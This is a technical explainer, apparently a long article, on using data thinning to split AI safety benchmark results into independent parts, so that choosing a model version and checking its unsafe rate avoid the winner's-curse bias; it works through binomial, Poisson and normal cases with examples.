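# Data thinning for held-out splits of an AI benchmark, and the bias it brings into safety comparisons

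## Why one benchmark is split, and what data thinning does

Data thinning randomly splits an observation, such as a count or a measurement, into independent parts that can be combined to recover the original. An analyst can use one part to choose or fit a model and the other to check the result. This matters for AI safety benchmarks because developers may have only one small set of test scores for both steps. A developer might compare several versions of a model, keep the one that looks safest, and report that same score as evidence of its safety. On average, the reported score overstates how safe the version is, even if everyone is honest and the test is sound.

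### Items, runs and noise

A safety benchmark is a fixed list of prompts or questions, called items. Testers send each item to an AI model and collect the answer. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same item can get a safe answer one time and an unsafe answer another. Each sampled answer is called a run. A judge, either a person or a second model that classifies text, marks each answer safe or unsafe. The unsafe rate of an item is the probability that the judge marks an answer to it unsafe, and the unsafe rate of a model is the average of those probabilities over all items. Some benchmarks also sort their items into hazard categories, one for each kind of harm, and score each category separately.

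A test only estimates a model's true unsafe rate. If 12 out of 100 answers are unsafe, the estimate is 12%, and repeating the test would probably give a different number. Bias is the difference between the average estimate over many imagined repeats and the true rate. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the score. For a model with a true unsafe rate of 10%, tested once on each of 100 items, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

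That 3-point standard error has two sources. Run noise comes from sampling different answers to the same items, and item noise comes from which items are in the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark is a random sample from a large pool of prompts. Four in five of these prompts never produce an unsafe answer, and the rest each do so half the time, so the average unsafe rate is again 10%. Run noise then has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and item noise has one of 2 points. Their variances add up to 5 + 4 = 9, whose square root is 3. Running each item more times reduces the run noise, but reducing the item noise requires more items.

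### The safest of twenty

For example, a developer might measure twenty versions of a model, each with a true unsafe rate of exactly 10% and a standard error of 3 points, and pick the version with the lowest measured rate. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of twenty measurements is on average 1.87 standard errors below the mean, so the expected measured rate of the chosen version is about 10 − 1.87 × 3 = 4.4%. (An exact calculation with whole numbers of unsafe answers out of 100 gives 4.8%.) The chosen version would look more than twice as safe as it is, though all twenty are equally safe. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the corresponding number of standard errors as 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

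Each of the twenty scores is unbiased on its own, but keeping only the lowest introduces bias, because a version is more likely to be chosen when chance lowered its score. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and an ordinary error bar does not account for it. A 90% confidence interval around the lowest score contains the true 10% only if none of the twenty scores fell more than 1.64 standard errors too low, which happens with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

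The effect is smaller when the versions are tested on the same items, because an easy set of items lowers all twenty scores together and doesn't affect which one wins. If half the variance is shared in this way, the expected lowest score is 6.0% instead of 4.4%. The effect is also smaller when the candidates really differ. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated the choice of a winner and checked how often an ordinary 90% interval contained the winner's true value. It did so in fewer than 1% of datasets when the candidates were all alike, in 78% when they differed moderately, and in 89% when one clearly stood out.

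The same inflation appears in published AI results, though the measurements so far concern capability scores. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, repeatedly resampled the tasks of 14 benchmarks and re-ranked the models each time. They estimate that the top score overstates the leader's performance by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, with the largest gap on an instruction-following benchmark with 50 tasks and 81 models. Hu and Tang studied a more severe case, in which a language model rewrites its own instructions over many rounds and keeps whatever scores better on a small, reused set of items. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the reused set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The arithmetic is the same whatever the judge is looking for, so there is little reason to expect safety scores to be free of this inflation.

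### The item split and its price

The usual remedy is an item split, which holds some items back. The developer ranks the twenty versions on 50 of the 100 items and scores the winner on the other 50. Those 50 had no influence on the choice, so the second score has no selection bias. The items must be independent of one another, but their scores can follow any distribution.

Splitting a small benchmark, however, makes the estimates less precise. With 50 items and a measured rate of 10%, the standard error is 4.2 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 2% to 18%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many items. The choice also becomes less reliable, because a ranking based on only 50 items is more affected by chance. Hu and Tang scored the starting and the current instruction on 64 items that the loop never used. This removed the average bias from the reported gain, but single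 estimates were still off by about 6 points.

Many safety benchmarks are small enough for this to be a problem. In its catalogue of benchmarks, AIMS, a Stanford University lab, lists 100 items for *SimpleSafetyTests*, all blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence. It lists 400 for *HarmBench*, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, and 450 for *XSTest*. Fewer than 450 of the XSTest items can reveal an unsafe answer, because the benchmark pairs unsafe prompts with harmless ones that only sound dangerous, and the harmless ones measure needless refusal. The catalogue marks all three benchmarks as saturated, which usually means most models score near the top. When scores are that close, luck can decide the ranking.

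These sizes are not unusual. *SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, reviewed 144 open safety datasets and counted 42 with 1,000 entries or fewer. The smallest has 40 prompts, all about hate speech, so an even item split would leave 20 on each side.

The problem is worse within hazard categories. If a category has 20 items and the model fails on only one of them, the category will look unsafe in the part that contains that item and safe in the other. *Generalized data thinning using sufficient statistics* (Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the general drawbacks of splitting by observation, since each outlier goes to a single part. The paper adds that such a split allows no check on individual observations. An analyst who splits the fifty US states can validate a model only on the states left out of the fitting. Likewise, a tester who flags a benchmark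 item as dangerous in the first part will find no further answers to that item in the second.

### What thinning does instead

Data thinning divides the result on each item and leaves the list of items whole. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, define it by three properties:

1. The parts sum to the original observation.
2. The parts are independent of each other.
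3. Each part follows the same family of distributions as the original, up to a known change of scale.

A family of distributions is a type of random pattern with one or more numbers left unspecified. For example, the count of unsafe answers in a fixed number of runs follows such a pattern, and the unspecified number is the unsafe rate. The parts add up to the original data, so the division loses no information. Their independence makes the check valid, because good luck in one part is unrelated to luck in the other. Conveniently, the parts also belong to the same family as the full data, so a statistical model built for the full data also suits each part.

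Thinning splits a count at random, and the two pieces can be independent. If a fixed rule split a count of 12, either piece would reveal the other. Independence here describes how the pieces would behave over many repeats of the whole test, in which the total varies too. A count of unsafe answers in 20 runs could be the sum of two separate counts, each from 10 runs. Thinning starts with the total and randomly picks a pair of counts that could have produced it. With the right random rule, the pair behaves just as counts from two separate tests would.

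So if a model answers each of 100 items 20 times, an equal thinning gives every item one unsafe count out of 10 in the first part and another out of 10 in the second. The first part serves to choose or fit, the second to check. The split fraction, written ε, is the share of the statistical information that goes into the first part, here one half. With the pool of prompts described earlier, where one prompt in five trips the model half the time, the noise in the measured unsafe rate works out as follows, in percentage points:

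| Data used | Items | Runs per item | Run noise | Item noise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 100 | 20 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| Half of an item split | 50 | 20 | 0.71 | 2.83 | 2.92 |
| Half after thinning | 100 | 10 | 0.71 | 2.00 | 2.12 |

The thinned half is almost as precise as the full benchmark, but both thinned parts contain the same items, so they share the same item noise. A version that happens to do well on exactly these 100 prompts, or that had them in its training data, will do well in both parts, and the second part will not reveal the problem. Thinning only checks whether the winner's advantage on these items is more than luck in the sampled answers, while an item split also checks whether the advantage carries over to other prompts of the same kind.

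A single safe-or-unsafe verdict cannot be divided, so a benchmark with one run per item cannot be thinned item by item. Some scores also have a different expected value on a thinned part than on the full data. This difference, called the thinning gap here, can bias a comparison between models.

Data thinning is different from benchmark compression, which picks a subset of items so that testers can run fewer of them. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) surveys methods that try to recover the full score or ranking from part of an evaluation, with lower cost as a main aim. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports a 200-fold reduction in benchmark size that preserves the ranking of models. A subset picked to reproduce the full result cannot serve as an independent check on that result, because it reproduces the same chance errors. Thinning doesn't save money, because the tester runs the whole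 benchmark, usually several times, and then divides the results.

### Where the method comes from

Statisticians have worried about choosing and checking on the same data since at least the 1940s. The obvious remedy is to split the data and use a separate part for each step. David Cox's *A note on data-splitting for the evaluation of significance levels* (1975) is an early analysis of this approach. It studied a simple problem with many normal means and found that splitting performed well compared with a natural alternative. Critics have complained ever since that two people who split the same data at random may end up answering different questions.

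In 2018, Xiaoying Tian and Jonathan Taylor proposed that analysts add noise to the data instead of dividing the sample, and make their selection on the noisy copy. Rasines and Young (2021), in *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference*, developed this into an alternative to data splitting. For normally distributed data with known variance, one draw of artificial noise yields two independent noisy copies, and the analyst selects on one and draws conclusions from the other. They proved that in linear models the resulting confidence intervals are shorter, on average, than those from the matching random data split.

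In *Data fission*, Leiner, Duan and colleagues (2023) extended the idea beyond the normal distribution. Their method produces two pieces that together recover the original observation, but the pieces are independent only in a few special cases. In the other cases, the analyst has to work out the distribution of the second piece given the first, which can be hard. Neufeld and colleagues restored independence for a broad class of distributions, including the binomial, which describes unsafe counts over repeated runs with a constant unsafe rate. Dharamshi and colleagues then relaxed the first of the three properties, so that the parts need not add up to the original as long as some known function of them recovers it exactly. Under this wider definition, Cox's data splitting is also a form of thinning, in which the function puts the subsamples back together.

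All of this work is in statistics. Searches of preprints and the web up to December 2026 found no published study that applies data thinning to an AI safety benchmark. The closest studies use survey and social data. *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* (2026) uses thinning to check models that estimate figures for small regions from survey samples. Chen and Lei (2025), in *Compound Estimation for Binomials*, estimate many yes-or-no rates at once in data on hiring discrimination, education and innovation. The statistical structure of such data is much like that of a table of unsafe counts, with firms or colleges in place of benchmark items.

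## Which kinds of benchmark scores can be thinned

An analyst can thin a benchmark result only if its distribution can arise by combining independent parts. The random rule that produces the parts must also work without the true unsafe rate, which the analyst is trying to estimate. The simplest kind of result, a single safe-or-unsafe mark per item, doesn't meet these conditions. Most other kinds do, though the analyst often needs to know one extra number.

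The table lists the usual forms, mostly following the catalogue of distributions in Neufeld and colleagues. A split "holds out" a kind of noise if noise of that kind in the first part is unrelated to that in the second. Here r is the number of runs per item and ε is the split fraction.

| Form of result | Distribution | What the analyst must know | Noise the split holds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes/no mark per item | Bernoulli | No split exists | None |
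| Yes/no marks from r runs per item | Binomial | r, with εr a whole number | Run noise |
| Graded marks from r runs per item | Multinomial | r, with εr a whole number | Run noise |
| Incident count, constant rate | Poisson | Nothing | Chance in how many incidents occur |
| Incident count, varying rate | Negative binomial | A parameter for how much the rate varies | The same chance, plus variation in the rate |
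| Category average | Normal | Its standard error | Whatever the standard error includes |

### Why a single yes/no mark has no split

A yes/no mark follows the Bernoulli distribution. It equals 1 (unsafe) with probability θ and 0 (safe) otherwise. Dharamshi and colleagues proved that no function can thin such a mark.

A yes/no mark cannot be split into two independent parts that add up to it and both carry information. A constant carries no information, so each part must take at least two values. Because the parts are independent, any value of one can occur with any value of the other. Low with low, low with high, and high with high therefore give three different sums, but a yes/no mark has only two possible values.

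Under the wider definition of thinning, the parts need not add up to the original data, so the proof needs a second step. Dharamshi and colleagues showed that, for a large class of distributions that includes the Bernoulli, any function that thins the data must add some function of the first part to some function of the second.

This is because the splitting rule can't depend on θ, so the two parts together contain exactly the same evidence about θ as the original mark. The log of the ratio of the pair's probabilities under two candidate rates, θ and θ₀, must therefore equal log(θ/θ₀) for an unsafe mark and log((1 − θ)/(1 − θ₀)) for a safe one. Because the parts are independent, this log ratio is also the sum of one term from each part. The first step showed that a sum of two independent terms can't take exactly two values unless one term is constant. The part with the constant term contains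 no information about θ.

A similar argument rules out thinning a single graded mark, such as one harm rating from 1 to 5. Adding more items with one mark each doesn't help if the analyst wants both parts to cover every item, because none of those marks can be split.

### Data fission and its dependent parts

An analyst with one mark per item can still use data fission, at the price of independence. In the recipe of Leiner and colleagues, the analyst picks a flip probability p and flips each mark with that probability. The noisy copy is the first part, used for choosing. The second part is the original mark. The two are plainly related, so the analyst has to judge the original against its distribution given the copy:

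- If the copy is unsafe, the original is unsafe with probability θ(1 − p) / [θ(1 − p) + (1 − θ)p].
- If the copy is safe, the original is unsafe with probability θp / [θp + (1 − θ)(1 − p)].

If the true unsafe rate is 10% and the flip probability is 20%, the copy is unsafe 26% of the time. The original is unsafe with probability 31% if the copy is unsafe and 2.7% if the copy is safe, both of which differ from the 10% that the tester wants to estimate.

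Ignoring this dependence leads to false findings. *Discussion of "Data fission"* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2024) re-examines an example from Leiner and colleagues, who used noisy copies to pick variables that seemed to predict a yes/no outcome and then fitted an ordinary logistic regression, a standard model for probabilities, to the original outcomes. Neufeld and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets, each with 500 outcomes and 50 variables that had no effect on them. The tests on the selected variables did not keep false positives at the intended rate.

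Their repair for this model is simply to add a known constant to the regression for each observation: log((1 − p)/p) if the copy is 1, and the negative of that if it is 0. The false positive rate then fell to the intended level. In a second simulation with three real effects, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true values 94% or 95% of the time. A safety tester could use the same method to find features of prompts that predict unsafe answers. In their 2026 review, Neufeld and colleagues also list networks as an area where statisticians now apply fission to yes/no data.

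Each new model needs its own correction, though, and the two parts cannot swap roles. Once the analyst knows the original mark, the copy holds no further information about θ, because it differs from the mark only through a coin flip of known probability. This rules out the usual form of cross-validation, in which each part takes a turn as the check.

Splitting a score into dependent parts can also waste information. Neufeld and colleagues proved that, when both kinds of split exist and give the first part the same amount of information, the independent split is at least as efficient for the check. For a Poisson count, one dependent split produces confidence intervals with infinite expected width. So fission makes sense mainly where thinning is impossible, as with single marks.

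### The item split as a form of thinning

The other way to handle single marks is the ordinary item split, which under the wider definition thins the whole list of marks at once. Dharamshi and colleagues start from a sorted list of n results and divide it at random into two sublists. Every division into sublists of the chosen sizes has the same probability, just as when an analyst splits items at random. Joining the sublists and sorting them again rebuilds the original list.

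The argument requires the results to be independent and identically distributed, meaning that each is drawn independently from the same distribution. Sorting yes/no marks discards their order and keeps only the number of unsafe answers. If each item can be treated as a random draw from a large pool, the number of unsafe answers among m items is binomial, and splitting the items at random is the same as thinning that number.

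Benchmark items usually differ in how often they draw an unsafe response, and people often write or collect them by hand, so an analyst may want to treat the list as fixed. In that case the two parts of the split are no longer independent. Let the items have unsafe rates p₁, …, pₘ with mean p̄ and variance v = (1/m) Σ(pᵢ − p̄)², and give each item one run. The analyst puts n₁ randomly chosen items in the first part and the remaining n₂ = m − n₁ in the second. Let A and B be the unsafe counts in the first and second parts.

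1. For any given assignment, A and B come from different items. Their run noise is independent and adds nothing to the covariance.
2. The expected value of A is S, the sum of the rates in the first part. The expected value of B is mp̄ − S, because the rates of all the items have a fixed total.
3. The covariance of A and B is therefore the covariance of S and mp̄ − S, which is −Var(S).
4. S is the sum of n₁ numbers drawn without replacement from m numbers with variance v. Its variance is n₁n₂v/(m − 1).

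So Cov(A, B) = −n₁n₂v/(m − 1). The covariance is negative because an easy item that lands in one part is missing from the other. With 100 items, of which 80 never produce an unsafe answer and 20 do so half the time, v = 0.04 and an even split gives a covariance of −1.01. Each count has a variance of about 3.5, so the correlation is about −0.29. If a version looks safe in the first part because easy items went there, it will tend to look worse than it is in the second.

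With unequal rates, the covariance is zero only if the items themselves are treated as random draws. Suppose they come from a pool whose rates have variance σ². On average, v is then σ²(m − 1)/m, which makes the negative term −n₁n₂σ²/m. But an unusually hard draw of items raises the expected count in both parts. This adds a covariance of +n₁n₂σ²/m, which cancels the negative term.

Developers can treat the items as draws if they want to know about prompts of this kind in general and the benchmark resembles a sample of such prompts, but not if they must report on these exact 100 prompts.

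### Several runs per item

With several runs, the analyst can split within each item and avoid this problem. The number of unsafe answers in r runs is binomial if the runs are independent and the item's unsafe rate stays the same across them. The split fraction must put a whole number of runs in each part, so five runs allow fractions of 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5. A single run can't be split this way because its score is Bernoulli, and a Bernoulli score can't be thinned.

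If the tester kept the mark for every run, the analyst can put some runs in the first part and the rest in the second. Thinning is useful when only the total for each item remains. Chen and Lei describe this use, with examples such as the number of students in a school and the number who pass a test. They prove that the split gives an unbiased estimate of the squared error of any estimator of the underlying rates, which lets an analyst compare estimators without knowing the true rates.

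The split holds out only the random variation between runs. Because each item keeps its own unsafe rate, the two parts are independent for a fixed list of items, no matter how much the rates differ.

This holds only if the analyst splits the results item by item. Suppose each of the 100 items in the example gets 20 runs, and the tester publishes only the total number of unsafe answers out of 2,000. If the analyst thins that total as one binomial count, the covariance formula applies again with m = 2,000, and an even split again gives a correlation of −0.29. Extra runs don't remove this correlation, because randomly dividing the total no longer keeps each item balanced between the parts.

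### Graded marks

Some judges give grades instead of yes/no marks. With r runs per item, the counts of each grade follow a multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes. The same rule about whole numbers of runs applies. An analyst who has only the average grade can treat it as approximately normal, but must know its variance, because no thinning exists for a single normal observation whose mean and variance are both unknown.

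A split of graded marks holds out different things depending on what the tester repeated. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges scored the same responses to 29 questions 50 times. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance in scores, and the judges' inconsistency on the same question accounted for 44.7%.

Splitting those 50 scores would hold out the judge's inconsistency, but both parts would still be ratings of the same answer. To also hold out noise in the model's answers, a tester has to sample a new answer for every score. Neither design removes a steady bias, such as a judge's leniency about one topic, because it affects both parts equally.

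### Incident counts

Some safety tests count incidents with no fixed number of attempts. For example, a tester might run an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) through a week of simulated office work and count its harmful actions. If incidents occur independently at a constant rate, the count is Poisson. The analyst can then thin it at any split fraction by randomly assigning each incident to one of two parts, without knowing anything else.

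Real rates may vary, perhaps because some weeks contain riskier tasks. The counts then vary more than Poisson counts would. Splitting them with the ordinary Poisson rule would leave the two parts positively correlated, since a bad week raises both. The negative binomial distribution describes one common form of this variation, and its own thinning rule makes the two parts independent if the analyst knows how much the rate varies.

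As with items, the right rule depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. The Poisson split is correct for estimating the rate in the particular week the agent worked, and both parts should reflect how risky that week was. To estimate the rate over weeks in general, the analyst also has to hold out the variation between weeks.

### Category averages with standard errors

Published results often give only an average and a standard error for each hazard category. An analyst can thin the average by treating it as normally distributed, with variance equal to the squared standard error. *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* does this with regional averages from surveys. For normal data with known variance, the independent form of data fission gives the same two parts up to a change of scale, so the difficulties with dependent parts don't arise.

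The artificial noise in this split has to match the standard error, so the standard error determines which sources of variation the split holds out. Consider a category of 25 items with 20 runs each, drawn from a pool in which one prompt in five makes the model fail half the time. If the tester treats the items as fixed, the standard error includes only run noise and is 1.0 percentage point. If the tester computes it from the spread of the item scores, it also includes item noise and is 4.1 points.

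An analyst who thins with the 4.1-point standard error gets two parts that behave like results from separate draws of items, although both come from the same 25 prompts. Splitting the runs cannot do this. Thinning assumes that the items resemble random draws and that the average is close to normally distributed, and the second assumption is doubtful for a small category with very few failures. A wrong standard error makes the parts correlated. When several versions answer the same items, their averages share item noise, so the analyst also needs the covariances between those averages.

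Standard errors often leave out important sources of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured several of them on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Messing took 36 demonstration prompts and the responses of four models, which left 141 prompt–response pairs after dropping three refusals, and had three AI judges mark them. The variance of the average score divided as follows:

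| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between prompt–response pairs | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular pairs | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% |
| Repeated calls to the same judge | under 0.5% |

In Messing's safety and political-ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. If an analyst uses the usual standard error to thin a category average, the effect of the chosen judge stays in both parts, and a version that happens to score well with that judge will pass the check.

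Messing repeated the judging but kept the responses fixed, so any luck in sampling those responses counts among the differences between pairs. The figure of under 0.5% therefore does not mean that run noise is negligible in safety tests.

### How much of the noise comes from the runs

The value of splitting runs depends on how much run noise there is to hold out. One useful measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in single marks that comes from differences between items. It is 1 when every run of an item gives the same verdict, 0 when all items have the same unsafe rate, and 0.44 for the example pool above.

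Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how closely repeated runs agree on a code benchmark. They ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs per prompt, or 15,840 runs in total. The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, and any split of the runs on those problems gives the same result in both parts.

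At five runs per problem, run noise made up a median of only 6.4% of the variance in a model's score, so more than nine tenths of the variance would remain in both parts after a split of the runs. Zhou and colleagues also computed the interval from pooling all the runs into one binomial count. It was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide for the fixed list. With intervals that allowed for item noise, the data could not distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard.

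These measurements come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how randomly a model samples its text, and higher values usually increase run noise. Zhou and colleagues also warn that cached answers or changes in the provider's system could make repeated runs dependent on each other, in which case the binomial model would no longer hold.

For safety refusals, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) offers a partial comparison. It tested prompts with five random seeds at each temperature. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of prompts got both refusals and compliant answers at temperature 0, and 12% to 24% did at temperature 1.0. The judge caused some of these mixed results, including at least 9 of the 81 for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0.

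In the example pool, which has an intraclass correlation of 0.44, about 19% of prompts would show flips across five runs, so this much run noise is plausible at high temperature. But flip rates alone don't determine the intraclass correlation, because it also depends on how much rates differ between items.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not reliably make repeated runs identical. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran 10 reasoning strategies and 12 models on six tasks, 30 times each. In a subset of these tests, scores varied about as much from run to run at temperature 0 as at 0.7.

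In their breakdown, repeats account for only 0.6% to 1.2% of the variance, but that figure covers only shifts that affect a whole run. Changes in the answer to a single item fall into the unexplained remainder, which was 24.8% of the variance across strategies and 26.7% across models. Treating the smaller figure as the total run noise would therefore underestimate how much a split of the runs can hold out.

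When two models are tested on the same items, as the twenty versions were, the item noise they share cancels in the difference between their scores, but run noise does not. Run noise therefore makes up a larger share of the error in a comparison than in a single model's score.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that run noise was usually larger than item noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from items was typically less than half of that from runs. On the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth in one comparison of two training runs from the same starting point.

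When a developer compares close versions of one model, splitting the runs may therefore hold out most of the noise that affects which version wins, even if it holds out little of the noise in each score. How much it holds out can depend on the sampling temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that run noise dominated the comparisons at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise dominated at 0.2, while the total noise was about the same. All of Wang's data come from tests of correct answers, so the balance between run noise and item noise in safety scores still has to be measured.

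## How to make the split and check it

The second part of a thinned result is a fair check only if nothing in it influenced the choice, so the order of the steps matters. A developer choosing among versions of a model would proceed as follows:

1. Write down the question and the metric, such as which version has the lowest average unsafe rate on these 100 items.
2. Choose the split fraction ε. A larger fraction makes the choice more reliable and the check noisier.
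3. Fix a random seed and let a script thin the results before anyone sees the full scores.
4. Choose a version, or fit a statistical model, using the first part alone.
5. Rescale. On average the parts contain ε and 1 − ε of the full count, so divide each by its share, or divide the unsafe answers in each part by the runs in that part.
6. Score the choice on the second part and report that score with its own standard error.
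7. Record the seed with the result, so that others can repeat the split.

Step 4 covers every decision that depends on the data, including which items to drop as faulty and which hazard categories to merge. When Neufeld and colleagues analysed gene activity in single cells, they selected genes on the first part and kept the same genes in the second.

Looking through the data to choose what to test also counts as using the data. Dharamshi and colleagues simulated a series of measurements with constant variance, searched it for points where the variance seemed to change, and tested those points on the same data. The tests wrongly found a change at 20 of the 42 points.

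The same steps apply to fitting a model. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a table of 250 rows and 100 columns, where each cell was a binomial count out of 100. The table had ten underlying patterns, and they fitted models with increasing numbers of patterns. The error on the data used for fitting fell with every added pattern. When they fitted the models to a first part holding 80% of the information, the error on the second part was lowest at ten patterns, the correct number.

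### Why thinning comes before the choice

Suppose a developer tests twenty versions on a hazard category of 10 items, with 10 runs per item. Every version has a true unsafe rate of 10% on every item, so their scores differ only through run noise. Each version gets 100 marks, so the lowest of the twenty full scores averages 4.8%, as before.

If the developer picks that version first and thins its results afterwards, the second part also averages 4.8%. If the full count is x, the expected count in the second part is (1 − ε)x, which rescales to exactly the full score. The full count already includes the luck that got the version picked, and thinning divides that luck proportionally between the parts.

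Now suppose the developer thins first, with six runs per item in the first part, and picks the version with the lowest first-part score. That score averages 3.5%, but the same version's second-part score averages 10%, the true value. Its full score averages 6.1% because it still includes the first part, which was low by chance. The developer should therefore report only the second-part score.

A developer who has already seen the full scores can sample new runs on the same items, since the random variation in new answers is unrelated to the choice. The developer can also correct for the choice mathematically. In their 2026 review, Neufeld and colleagues describe a method that treats the winning score as a normal variable cut off at the runner-up's score, because the winner must have beaten the runner-up. This method needs no split, but the developer must be able to state the selection rule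 exactly, so it can't correct for a choice made by informal browsing. The confidence interval also becomes extremely wide when the top two scores are close, and its expected width is infinite.

A third option is to widen all the intervals until they are likely to all contain their true values at once. The review tests this in a simulation where one candidate is truly four standard errors better than the rest. The widened 90% intervals contained the selected candidate's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate won. Ordinary intervals never contained it in those cases. An interval from an independent second part of the data keeps its stated reliability even when the wrong candidate wins.

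### Splitting a count of unsafe answers

If an item has 10 runs, 3 of them unsafe, a split fraction of 0.6 puts 6 runs, chosen at random, in the first part. The number of unsafe answers in that part follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes how many marked objects appear in a random sample drawn without replacement. The probability of k unsafe answers is C(3, k) × C(7, 6 − k) / C(10, 6), where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n.

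| Unsafe in first part (of 6) | Chance | First-part rate | Unsafe in second part (of 4) | Second-part rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7/210 | 0% | 3 | 75% |
| 1 | 63/210 | 17% | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 105/210 | 33% | 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 35/210 | 50% | 0 | 0% |

Shuffling the logged runs gives the same result. If the developer puts the ten runs in random order and assigns the first six to the first part, all 210 possible sets of six runs are equally likely. Seven of those sets contain no unsafe answer, 63 contain one, and so on down the table. Chen and Lei likewise describe the draw as selecting some of the original yes/no samples. When the log exists, shuffling also lets the developer read the unsafe answers in the first part while those in the second stay sealed.

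To prove that the parts are independent, suppose an item has r runs and unsafe rate θ, and m of the runs go to the first part. The unsafe counts in the first and second parts are a and b, and their total is x = a + b.

1. The total equals x with probability C(r, x) θˣ (1 − θ)ʳ⁻ˣ.
2. Given that total, the first part gets a unsafe answers with probability C(m, a) × C(r − m, b) / C(r, x). This counts the places that the unsafe answers can occupy, and it agrees with the table. For a = 1 it gives 36/120, which equals 63/210.
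3. Multiplying the two cancels C(r, x) and leaves [C(m, a) θᵃ (1 − θ)ᵐ⁻ᵃ] × [C(r − m, b) θᵇ (1 − θ)ʳ⁻ᵐ⁻ᵇ].

The first bracket depends only on a and the second only on b, so the parts are independent. Each bracket is a binomial probability with the original rate θ. Step 2 doesn't contain θ, so the developer can make the draw without knowing θ.

Neufeld and colleagues prove independence more generally by comparing the two parts to two separate tests, an argument they credit to earlier work on time series and related distributions. The combined count from a separate six-run test and four-run test has the same distribution as the real total. Given that total, thinning draws the first part from the same distribution as the six-run count, so the two parts are independent, just as the separate tests are. The argument needs only a family of distributions in which the sum of independent members also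 belongs to the family, so it also covers Poisson counts and normal averages.

### Splitting a category average

To split a category average y with variance d, the developer draws the first part from a normal distribution with mean εy and variance ε(1 − ε)d, then subtracts it from y to get the second part.

Suppose the average is 12% with a standard error of 3 percentage points, so d = 9, and ε = 0.6. The first part then has mean 7.2 and variance 0.6 × 0.4 × 9 = 2.16, or a standard deviation of 1.47. If the draw gives 6.0, the second part is 12 − 6.0 = 6.0. Rescaling gives 6.0 / 0.6 = 10% for the first part and 6.0 / 0.4 = 15% for the second. Their standard errors are 3/√0.6 = 3.9 points and 3/√0.4 = 4.7 points.

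The first part is εy + z and the second is (1 − ε)y − z, where z is the added noise. The shared y contributes ε(1 − ε)d to their covariance. The noise enters with opposite signs and contributes −ε(1 − ε)d, so the covariance is zero, which for jointly normal variables means the two parts are independent.

Rescaled parts can fall outside the range from 0% to 100%. With an average of 1% and a standard error of 1 point, about 21% of draws at ε = 0.6 give a negative second part. The developer should leave these values as they are, because replacing them with zero would raise the average. Frequent negative values suggest that the normal model fits badly, which Chen and Lei warn can happen with small samples or low rates. In that case, the counts are a better starting point if they are available.

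The second part can also measure the error of a statistical model's estimates. *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* proves that the following quantity, averaged over categories, is an unbiased estimate of the mean squared error of estimates fitted to the first part:

(estimate from first part − rescaled second part)² − d / (1 − ε)

Noise in the second part adds d / (1 − ε) to the squared difference on average, so the formula subtracts that amount. Because the two parts are independent, this noise is unrelated to the error in the estimate. In the example, a model that estimated 11% from the first part would be 4 points away from the second part's 15%, and the formula would give 16 − 22.5 = −6.5. A true squared error can't be negative, so a single category gives little information about the error, and the developer has to average over many categories.

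### Independent on average, opposed in any one dataset

The table for the item with 3 unsafe answers seems to contradict the proof, because every row with a higher first-part rate has a lower second-part rate. Given the observed data, the two parts always add up to the same total, so they are perfectly negatively correlated.

The two parts are independent only over repeats of the whole test, where the total also varies. In the category example, variation in the total adds 2.16 to the covariance, because a high total raises both parts. Dividing a fixed total subtracts 2.16, so the covariance is zero.

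The check is therefore right only on average over possible datasets. If the true rate is 9% but the observed score is 12% by chance, the rescaled second part will average 12% over repeated splits of the same data, and using more seeds won't move that average towards 9%. *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* makes the same point about error estimates and notes that cross-validation also has this limitation.

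It also shows why the developer must fix the seed in advance. For the score of 12%, the rescaled second part has a standard deviation of 3.7 points across seeds. A developer who tried twenty seeds and kept the lowest result could report about 5%. Letting an outsider choose the seed would prevent this.

### Wrong variances

Splitting a category average requires the correct variance. If the developer assumes a variance that differs from the true one, Neufeld and colleagues show that the parts have covariance

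ε(1 − ε) × (true d − assumed d).

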